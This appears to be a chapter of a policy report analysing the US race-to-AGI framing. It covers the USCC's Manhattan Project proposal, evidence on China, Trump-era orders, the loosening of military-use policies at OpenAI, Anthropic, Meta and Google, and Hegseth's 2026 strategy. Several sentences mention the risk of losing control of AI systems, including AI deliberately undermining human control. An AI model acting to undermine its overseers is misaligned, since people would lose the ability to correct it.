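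Aschenbrenner rated China's models as comparable, at best, with those of second-tier American labs. But he thought China might outbuild American companies, because it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire United States possessed. He also thought lax security at American labs would let China steal their algorithms. He expected China to make an extraordinary effort "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI.

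He also presented the race as a way to protect safety. He wrote that developers might at some point need to stop for six months to make sure they could control their systems. Only a country with a comfortable lead could do so, and a two-month lead would leave no margin. He dismissed a treaty as unstable because each side would gain so much by breaking it. He was in effect advising the country to race now so that it could slow down later, but he did not say who would decide when the lead was large enough to slow down.

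In *The Project*, another chapter, Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He did not expect outright nationalisation, and suggested that the AI companies might instead work for the Pentagon, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. He called his main claim "descriptive", but he also recommended the project, calling it "the only sane" option.

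Five months later, the comparison appeared in an official document. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot make policy, published 32 recommendations on 19 November 2024. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, the Commission called for Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that this recommendation came first.

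The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign funded, multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted Congress to grant a "DX rating" to items in the AI industry. This is the top grade in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders ahead of all others. The system is based on the Defense Production Act, which President Biden had used to make developers report their safety tests. The Commission attached no safety condition to either request.

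### The Commission's evidence about China

Jacob Helberg, a member of the Commission and at the time a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics who searched the Commission's 793-page report on the day it came out found no evidence in it for this claim. The Commission mentioned AGI only where it recommended that the United States race to build it.

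The chapter does document China's general ambitions in AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. State funds and subsidies followed, and the armed forces began to buy AI. Of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI. This supports the claim that China wants a leading AI industry and intends to use AI in war, but it doesn't show that China is trying to build a machine that outperforms people at everything.

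The Commission itself judged that the United States led in AI models, total computing power, cloud services and advanced chips. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Alibaba's chairman had said in April 2024 that Chinese AI companies trailed American ones by at least two years. The Commission added that censorship might hold Chinese companies back, since the government required them to test each model with at least 20,000 questions to check that its answers were politically "safe".

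Some of its evidence did suggest the gap was closing. The share of elite AI researchers working in China rose from under 3% in 2019 to 12% in 2022. Some analysts thought the best Chinese models had matched GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on certain measures by June 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that convinced many Americans that China was closer than they had assumed. R1 was good evidence of what a Chinese company could do, but little evidence of whether the Chinese state had an AGI programme.

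The chapter also contains elementary mistakes. The Commission refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". Its definition of AGI is unclear. A system qualifies if it is "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but it must also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Congress could not tell from this when the programme would have succeeded. These errors suggest that no AI specialist checked the text closely, but they don't prove that the recommendation was wrong.

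### The case for a state project

A government project might be worth having even if China is not yet racing. Aschenbrenner's best arguments for such a project concern the weaknesses of private companies. He thinks no start-up can protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service without government vetting, secure buildings and constant monitoring. He also objects to letting a chief executive command the most powerful weapon in the world. Armed forces at least answer to elected leaders, courts and a legislature.

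His argument about safety is harder to dismiss. Competing companies cannot easily slow down, because each fears that the others will carry on. Anthropic's unilateral 2023 promise to pause had this problem. A single national project could delay a training run without losing ground to another American lab. Someone who wanted promises to pause to be kept could therefore favour a state project, provided its leaders cared about safety and China was far enough behind.

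*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examined the practical side of the Commission's proposal. It draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, special forces operators, constitutional lawyers and executives at leading AI labs. It took the proposal seriously, but warned that such a project would be hard to set up and secure.

### Objections to racing

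Kannegieter (2024) argued in August of that year that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI as soon as 2027 depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The objection was reasonable then, but it is much weaker now because AI has progressed so quickly since.

The value of a lead also depends on how AI develops. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts a world in which progress leads to superintelligence with one in which AI remains "bounded and jagged", excellent at mathematics or coding but weak elsewhere. In the first world, even a narrow lead might be decisive and justify enormous spending. In the second, a country would do better to get existing AI into wide use. A lead's value also depends on how easily others can catch up by spying, copying or obtaining leaked weights. The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union, helped by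 its spies, tested one only four years after the United States.

The most serious objection is that a state bid for superintelligence would provoke rivals to sabotage it, or would escalate into a wider conflict. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), though they accept that superintelligence would be decisive. A government that expects to be at a rival's mercy has strong reason to act before the project is finished, for example through cyberattacks.

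Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the cold war's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not advocating attacks. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, so each power can threaten the other's, and that threat might discourage both from bidding for dominance. This deterrence requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show whether the researchers inside have made a breakthrough.

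AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* describes a similar danger, which it calls the "Manhattan Trap". If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, as those who favour racing believe, China would rationally regard an American project as a threat to its existence. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that the winner could eliminate an enemy's nuclear deterrent strengthens China's reason to strike first. The essay also argues that racing makes developers more likely to lose control of their systems, and that superintelligence may damage the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

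As a partial answer, Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against countries that gave up their own projects, modeled on the nuclear agreements of the 1950s and 1960s. China would have to trust that promise when the United States was about to become unassailable, and it seems unlikely to do so if Washington has just announced a race.

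The wartime precedent should also make people cautious about fears that a rival is ahead. The United States built the bomb because it feared that Germany would do so first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to having a weapon, but the United States continued its work.

### What China has actually been doing

Public documents from 2025 suggest that the Chinese government is concerned mainly with spreading AI through the economy. The State Council's guidelines for its "AI+" initiative, published that August, set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government could meet these adoption targets without AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American talk of a race to superintelligence went well beyond the evidence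 about Chinese intentions.

Some people in China do want AGI. DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive have both named it as their company's goal. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, told officials to attach importance to a term that translates either as "artificial general intelligence" or, more modestly, as "general-purpose AI". In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University described state-backed work in that city as an alternative route to AGI that relies less on large language models and more on AI that learns from the physical and social world.

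The term "Manhattan Project" implies a crash programme with its own budget and chain of command. Outsiders have not found one in China, though it might be secret, as the original was. The public evidence justifies watching for a Chinese AGI project, but it did not justify Helberg's unqualified statement that China was already racing.

### What Washington adopted

Donald Trump promised to cancel Biden's Executive Order 14110 in December 2023, six months before *Situational Awareness* appeared. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, among 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. His general justification for the revocations dealt with diversity programmes, the border and inflation, and he gave no separate reason for revoking the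 AI order.

The revocation ended the duty to report safety tests and the instruction to make cloud companies report their foreign customers. The Commission had listed the proposed rules on reporting cloud customers among the ways to stop China from renting computing power it could not buy, so an administration acting mainly out of fear of China would have had good reason to keep that instruction.

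Trump gave fuller reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179. He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He ordered officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. An accompanying fact sheet said that Biden's requirements burdened companies and threatened American technological leadership. Security was one of several reasons, and Trump mentioned no particular threat.

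The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, was more openly about rivalry. Officials compared the contest to the space race, which led to a Moon landing rather than a weapon. They asked agencies to consider states' AI regulations when awarding federal money and to give less to states with burdensome rules. But they also called for research into understanding and controlling AI systems, and for screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. They wanted the renamed safety institute to test whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so in this case national security was a reason to keep a safety practice.

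The Energy Department, whose laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, adopted the comparison most eagerly. In April 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project" when announcing that the department had identified 16 federal sites where companies might build data centres. In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project.

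Genesis is a programme to speed up scientific research. The order told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform, then use AI on problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and materials. It did not make AGI a goal. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects by July 2026. That is a large sum for science, but Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. Genesis therefore seems more like a change in scientific priorities than a wartime mobilisation.

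Congress did not create the AGI programme that was the Commission's top recommendation. In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, it settled for a much smaller Pentagon steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. The race argument also failed when it was used directly against regulation. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws had warned that a patchwork of rules would help China, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

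Trump then pursued part of the same goal by executive order. In December 2025 he declared that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its AI companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. No other White House document of 2025 cited the threat from adversaries so directly as a reason to oppose existing rules. But the order could not repeal any state law, and Trump's example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

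The language became grander in 2026. On 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced under the words "Ushering in Super Intelligence". The administration unveiled an accord with industry at the same time. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance stressed a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

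Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal efforts and "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, which suggests that the White House sees AI as a security matter. The force will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not specified the force's powers or any oversight of it. Two months later Frances Townsend, formerly George W. Bush's homeland security adviser, was still suggesting what it should do, in an article that RealClearPolitics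 listed as *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026).

### Was a threat the reason given?

Aschenbrenner, the Commission, Wright and Trump all cited a foreign rival, in public and in writing, as a reason to spend money and build quickly. The evidence that rivalry drove the removal of safety rules is weaker. The most important federal rule to be removed was the duty to report safety tests, and Trump had promised to abolish it before the Manhattan Project comparison was in wide use. At the time, he and his party gave innovation and ideology as their reasons. When Trump revoked Biden's order, nobody in the White House argued that a new threat had made safety testing obsolete, as Gonzales had argued about the Geneva Conventions.

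The administration's chip policy is also hard to reconcile with fear of losing a race. The Commission had called advanced semiconductors a Chinese weakness and thought China unlikely to catch up on its own in producing the best AI chips at scale. In the summer of 2025 the administration nonetheless let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue. That December Trump announced that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a larger share. Officials argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That is a strategic reason, but a government that believed a lead of a few months could decide a war would not sell these chips to its rival.

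The best evidence on the other side is the order against state AI laws, in which Trump gave a contest with adversaries as the reason to remove restraints, as the theory of norm regress would predict. But by then he had been arguing against AI regulation on other grounds for two years, so the security argument probably strengthened an existing deregulatory policy. It also gave later opponents of AI rules a justification they could reuse.

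## How AI companies rewrote their limits on military use

Four leading AI companies loosened their limits on military use between January 2024 and February 2025. OpenAI deleted a ban on military use, Anthropic began writing exceptions for government customers, Meta exempted the United States and some of its allies, and Google withdrew its promise not to build weapons. Three of the four acted before the US administration changed in January 2025. Fear of China does not fully explain the changes, because OpenAI at first cited the need for clear writing and Anthropic cited the needs of public servants.

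### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

The Intercept reported that on 10 January 2024 OpenAI replaced its ban on "weapons development" and "military and warfare" with a general instruction not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", giving "develop or use weapons" as an example. This removed the ban on military use but slightly expanded the ban on weapons, since the old wording mentioned only their development.

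Armed forces could now use ChatGPT for paperwork and other tasks that hurt nobody. It was unclear what else they could use it for. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, was allowed to use the technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* cites a report in The Information that the new rule would probably let the Pentagon use OpenAI's software to interpret data or write code. Semafor also pointed out that data analysis can help soldiers kill. In Ukraine, software that sifts large amounts of data had alerted artillery crews to nearby Russian targets and greatly increased how quickly they could fire.

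OpenAI expanded its explanation within days. Felix first told The Intercept that the company had wanted a "clearer" and "more readable" document, with principles that ordinary users could remember. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Intercept updated its article on 16 January to include OpenAI's statement on military uses.

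The same week, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, defended the change at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Futurism quotes her as saying that the company previously had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people thought would rule out uses that OpenAI considered beneficial. Besides the DARPA project, OpenAI was talking to the government about tools to prevent veteran suicide.

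These are reasonable examples of harmless work that the old wording might have blocked. But OpenAI was already working with DARPA when it relaxed the rule, and that work may have been breaking it. In a statement that Verdict published, the company said it was "not clear" whether its previous policies would have allowed such projects. It gave the same answer when The Washington Times (2024) asked whether DARPA had violated the rules.

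Critics interviewed by The Intercept worried less about cybersecurity than about what else the new wording allowed. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer specialising in the safety of autonomous systems, said that OpenAI had replaced a clear prohibition with an emphasis on "flexibility and compliance with the law". Much of warfare is lawful, so compliance with the law is a weak limit. Khlaaf also expected the errors and biases of language models to increase civilian casualties. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the timing because armed forces were using AI to choose targets in Gaza. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, predicted that OpenAI could now support military command systems while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons.

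Nine months later, on 24 October 2024, OpenAI (2024) made a fuller case, writing that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development" and that AI could help to deter adversaries. The White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security the same day. By then OpenAI had set up a formal review in which two internal teams assessed each proposed national security use. It had in mind work such as logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm, and it repeated that nobody could use its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. A week earlier, in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, Lazzaro (2024) had objected that a model can support a deadly operation in many ways without functioning as a weapon. OpenAI's list did not answer this objection.

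### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited particular tasks but did not ban military customers, so a soldier could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for paperwork. Customers could not use Claude to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons" or for "battlefield management applications", which Anthropic listed with facial recognition and predictive policing as forms of covert tracking.

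A new version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June 2024, allowed the company to tailor use restrictions to the missions and legal powers of "certain governmental customers" in its contracts with them. Anthropic itself would judge whether the remaining limits and safeguards were adequate. The policy kept the ban on battlefield management. Its weapons rule added "produce" and "modify" but dropped "utilize", so it no longer expressly prohibited using a weapon with Claude's help. A separate rule still prohibited facilitating any act of violence.

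Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* explained that the first exceptions let selected agencies use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns and giving early warning of another country's military activities. The company said its other restrictions remained, including those on "the design or use of weapons". The weapons rule had just lost its reference to use, but since the announcement still listed use as restricted, the deletion was probably loose drafting and not a plan to help people use weapons. Anthropic limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the risk tiers in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

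Anthropic justified the exceptions by saying that governments have unique needs and legal authorities. It said it hoped that warning of an attack would open "a window for diplomacy", but it did not mention China or an AI race. Outsiders could not tell which agencies had exceptions or exactly what their contracts allowed. The new clause also set no limit on how far an exception could go. Anthropic said it had kept the weapons ban for its government customers, but its policy allowed it to negotiate that ban away too.

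### Meta exempts its own government

Meta releases the weights of its Llama models, so people can download the models and run them themselves. Its acceptable use policy for Llama 3 prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", which was at least as broad as OpenAI's old ban. In November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that Meta was making Llama available to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. The governments of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand received similar access, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. Clegg did not mention the ban, which still applied to other users.

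Some of the work Clegg described was routine. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. But Scale AI was adapting the model for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". That is warfare in the ordinary sense of the word, so Meta's exemption for the US government covered the core of the prohibition as well as harmless uses. Clegg wrote that countries should follow international law and the principles in a political declaration on military AI that the United States and many allies had endorsed. He did not rule out any specific use, and it was unclear whether an agency could use Llama to design a weapon.

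Clegg's reason was competition with China. He argued that some open model would become the world's standard, as the Linux operating system had, and that China was investing heavily to make sure the model was Chinese, so wide adoption of Llama would help American security. Wide adoption would also benefit Meta. Meyer (2024), in a Fortune newsletter, connected the announcement to the dispute over open-source AI. Under American export rules, open-source encryption software can be restricted unless anyone may pass it on freely, and Meyer noted that Meta would not like officials to apply the same logic to AI.

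Just before the announcement, news broke that Chinese researchers had used Llama 2, an older version, to build a system for China's armed forces, according to an article in The Verge summarised in *Meta expands Llama AI access to U.S. government and defense partners*. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that one outdated American model was insignificant beside the trillion dollars China was investing in AI. The episode gave Meta a better argument than the one Clegg made. Because Meta could not control what people did with a model they had downloaded, its ban deterred law-abiding American agencies but did not stop researchers working for the Chinese military.

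In 2025 Meta opened Llama to more allies in Europe and Asia and worked with the American army on a pilot project to speed up routine repairs, according to MediaPost's *Meta Makes Its AI Models Available To US Military, Government Allies*. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) also describes wearable devices Meta is developing with Anduril, a defence technology start-up, to give soldiers "enhanced perception and decision-making capabilities".

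### Google withdraws its list

After the staff revolt over Project Maven, Google adopted a list in 2018 of AI applications it would not pursue. It kept the list until 4 February 2025, when it announced in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, that three "core tenets" would replace the old principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

Google kept parts of two of its four refusals. It said it would "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and would assess whether benefits substantially outweighed risks. It dropped its refusals to build weapons and to build surveillance technology that violates international norms, without replacing them. Its principles now allowed it to design AI for a weapon if it judged the weapon lawful and the benefits large enough. Google pointed to product policies and terms of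 use that still prohibited illegal uses, among other things, but did not say whether it intended to do weapons work.

Google gave several reasons for the update in its post. AI had turned from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and various democratic governments had published frameworks that companies could follow. Google also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said it believed "democracies should lead", nearly the same phrase OpenAI had used in October. It said companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

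Most of Google's reasons have no bearing on weapons. The spread of AI through everyday life is a reason to revise general principles, but it doesn't explain why Google had to drop its refusal to build weapons. Only the argument about competition comes close, and it is incomplete. Google had worked with the armed forces since 2018 while refusing to build weapons, and it did not explain why that arrangement was no longer adequate.

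Human Rights Watch objected that Google had abandoned a limit it had set for itself. That limit had never been tight, and when the principles first appeared, Fortune (2018) complained that it was unclear which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose". Before the 2025 change, Google had also stated on its principles page that "this list may evolve".

On the same day, Google published a stricter version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which deals with severe risks from its most advanced models. The new version added procedures for the danger that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control. Evidently, a company can become more permissive about military customers while becoming more careful about dangerous AI in general.

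### What the military bought

Commercial deals followed quickly. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services agreed to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies on a Palantir platform. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, officials would use it to review documents, find patterns in large amounts of data and help make decisions. The last use is vague and could involve decisions about budgets or air strikes. By then Scale AI's adapted version of Meta's model was called Defense Llama.

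OpenAI partnered with Anduril in December 2024, agreeing to deploy advanced AI for what Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025) calls "national security missions". The companies said they would focus on drone defense, helping operators detect and assess approaching aircraft faster. The project was an early test of OpenAI's new policy wording. A system that shoots down drones is a weapon and destroys property, and the policy still addressed both. But the drones have nobody on board, and the system's purpose is to protect people. It could therefore fit more easily under a rule whose stated principle was "Don't harm others" than under a ban on "military and warfare".

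In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a one-year contract worth up to $200 million. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the department had legally committed just under $2 million at the time of the award, and that OpenAI's prototypes would serve both back-office functions and frontline warfighting. The Washington Times quoted the department as citing "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI instead emphasized the department's "administrative operations", though it also offered custom models for national security to a limited number of government customers.

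On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025). The money was for "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", according to Engadget's *US government is giving leading AI companies a bunch of cash*. Agentic systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The quoted phrase could cover anything from ordering spare parts to choosing targets, so the public descriptions do not show whether any of the four companies was working on weapons.

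The order of events fits a commercial explanation, since Google received its award five months after dropping its list and OpenAI received its award seventeen months after dropping its ban. But the sums were small compared with OpenAI's revenue, which was then about $10 billion a year, several thousand times what the Pentagon had committed at signing. If money was the motive, the companies were probably thinking of later, larger contracts. Google also did not need to drop its list to sell administrative software, which the list had never prohibited.

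### Corrections or reversals

Before changing their policies, OpenAI and Meta barred both army clerks and missile designers from using their models, at least on paper. Anthropic and Google had always distinguished between the two jobs. The comparison below shows how each company's rules, read literally, treated four kinds of military work before its policy change and at the end of February 2025.

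| Military work | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta, for the US and listed allies | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office paperwork | Banned → allowed | Allowed throughout | Banned → allowed | Allowed throughout |
| Intelligence analysis | Banned → case by case | Partly banned → allowed for chosen agencies | Banned → allowed | Limited by international norms → no specific limit |
| Planning operations | Banned → unclear | Battlefield management banned throughout | Banned → allowed | Unclear → no stated ban |
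| Designing weapons | Banned throughout | Banned throughout | Banned → unclear | Banned → no stated ban |

The first row of the table offers the strongest case for calling these changes corrections. A ban that covers a clerk's spreadsheets is too broad, and when a company doesn't enforce it, customers learn to ignore the company's other rules. OpenAI had been unwilling to say whether it would enforce its ban, and Meta could not enforce its own. Neither rule seems to have stopped much military use. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept their prohibitions on designing weapons, which most people would consider the most important limits.

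That argument does not work for Google, whose rules already allowed paperwork and which removed only its limits on weapons and surveillance. It is weak for Meta, which exempted the planning of military operations as well as the maintenance manuals. Even OpenAI could have made a narrower correction by keeping its ban on "military and warfare" and listing exceptions for cyber defence, veterans' health and office work. Anthropic's exceptions for foreign intelligence took roughly that form, which made it much clearer to readers what had changed.

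Suchman's objection also applies to every row of the table except the first. Modern armed forces kill people through a long sequence of tasks, in which analysts find a target, planners choose how to attack it and a crew fires. A rule against developing or using weapons might cover only the last step. A language model is far more likely to contribute to the earlier steps, so a company could permit most of its product's uses in war and still truthfully say that it bans weapons work.

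By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited national security or intelligence uses "without our review and approval". In July 2026, OpenAI published principles for national security partnerships that "do not categorically exclude" offensive military operations. Targeting work is also "not categorically disallowed", although systems that automate much of the process require closer scrutiny. The company still refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, or the use of force without "appropriate human judgment and accountability".

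The principles define human judgment in much the same way as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration, the area and the other conditions of use. A weapon that chose its own targets within those bounds might meet this definition. OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon is stricter on this point because it bars the use of the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026).

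The rule has become tougher for the general public. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons", but lets OpenAI grant case-by-case exceptions to approved partners, with national security as the leading example. In January 2024 Felix had said that the ban on developing or using weapons applied to the military too. It now applies mainly to people outside the militaries that OpenAI has approved. The January 2024 change turned out to be the first step in a reversal, though it could fairly pass for a correction at the time.

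Anthropic, by contrast, tightened its published rules. In 2025 it named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives in its ban, according to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* reported that Anthropic's limits on surveillance had fewer exceptions than its competitors' and noted that OpenAI prohibited only "unauthorized" monitoring of individuals. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now also bars software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and the arming of drones. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an automated record of policy changes, dates this version to 12 November 2026. The policy still includes the clause on government contracts, so these rules bind a defence ministry only as far as its contract with Anthropic does.

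### How openly the companies made their case

OpenAI was the least open at first. It lifted its ban without announcing it, and gave a national security reason only after a journalist had noticed. Within a week, however, Makanju was publicly arguing that the old rule had been too broad. Any other company with a similar ban could have used the same argument.

Meta and Google announced their changes themselves and gave security arguments from the start. But Clegg's post for Meta did not mention that Llama's terms prohibited military use, and Google's post did not mention the company's earlier promise not to build weapons. Google did leave its 2018 principles online with a note at the top about the update, so anyone who followed the link could compare the two versions. Anthropic described its exceptions accurately and stated in its public policy that it could make them, though it had the least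 to disclose.

Unlike the CIA, which kept its prisons secret, the companies all published their new rules. They wanted customers to know that they were open to military work. But Meta and Google avoided saying that the old limits had been a mistake, or that a threat meant they could no longer keep them. Meta cited competition with China as a reason to support national security, and Google cited global competition without naming a rival. Readers had to infer that competition was also a reason to drop a restriction.

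OpenAI has since come closer to saying so, attributing the "evolution in our approach" in its 2026 principles to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and "the global threat environment". It invited staff to listening sessions before publishing the principles, and hired David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process. The policy page's changelog entry for 10 January 2024 still records only that OpenAI updated its rules "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

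## New United States government rules on military AI

Through 2025, AI companies still decided what armed forces could do with their models, though they had loosened their rules. In 2026, the US government set out to take that decision away from them. In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. In June, President Trump issued a broader policy for all national security agencies and cancelled Biden's.

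### What Biden's memorandum prohibited

Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024. Its full title, which AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* reproduces, puts American leadership in AI and its use for national security ahead of safety. Biden wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, and he told officials to simplify procurement so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete. The limits were in a separate framework, which the White House published the same day. It barred agencies from using AI to:

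- profile or track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer, or unlawfully discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or religion;
- infer a person's emotional state, with exceptions such as protecting the health of consenting staff;
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone;
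- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- issue intelligence reports based only on AI output without warning the reader;
- remove the human from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The rules allowed a second category, "high-impact" uses, under conditions. These uses included tracking people in real time using only biometrics for military action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train the operators. People then had to oversee and monitor the system. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these conditions.

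Some of the prohibitions added little because they covered only conduct that was already unlawful. Others, such as those on reading emotions and estimating casualties, went further than the law. None banned autonomous weapons, which stayed under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The framework also did not settle whether a company could impose its own limits.

These rules were less than three months old when Trump took office. He revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day but left Memorandum 25 in place for more than sixteen months, which suggests he did not at first see it as an urgent obstacle.

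### Hegseth's order of January 2026

In the strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins". He named no rival country. He set up seven priority projects, among them GenAI.mil, which puts commercial models in the hands of three million military and civilian staff, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents to help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.)

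Hegseth openly accepted some loss of safety. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. He gave no estimate of either risk.

He then told officials to eliminate "blockers", meaning policies that slow experiments and fielding. His list included testing and certification, as well as data sharing, contracting and hiring. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute.

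Directive 3000.09 does not come from a statute. Hegseth did not mention it, and since it has its own waiver procedure, he may not have meant the board to touch it. But the directive fits poorly with his demand that the latest commercial models be in use within 30 days of their public release. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if changes to its algorithms take it outside what the reviewers approved. An office that replaced the model inside such a weapon every few months could be in review almost continuously, and would have good reason to ask the board for help.

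The passage on ethics is headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", followed by "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth demanded that models have no "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers and that they be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Since 2020 the department had used "Responsible AI" for its five ethical principles. Hegseth kept the phrase but changed its meaning, much as the torture memos redefined "torture". He did not repeal the principles, but he ordered the department's AI office to bring all existing guidance into line with his memorandum.

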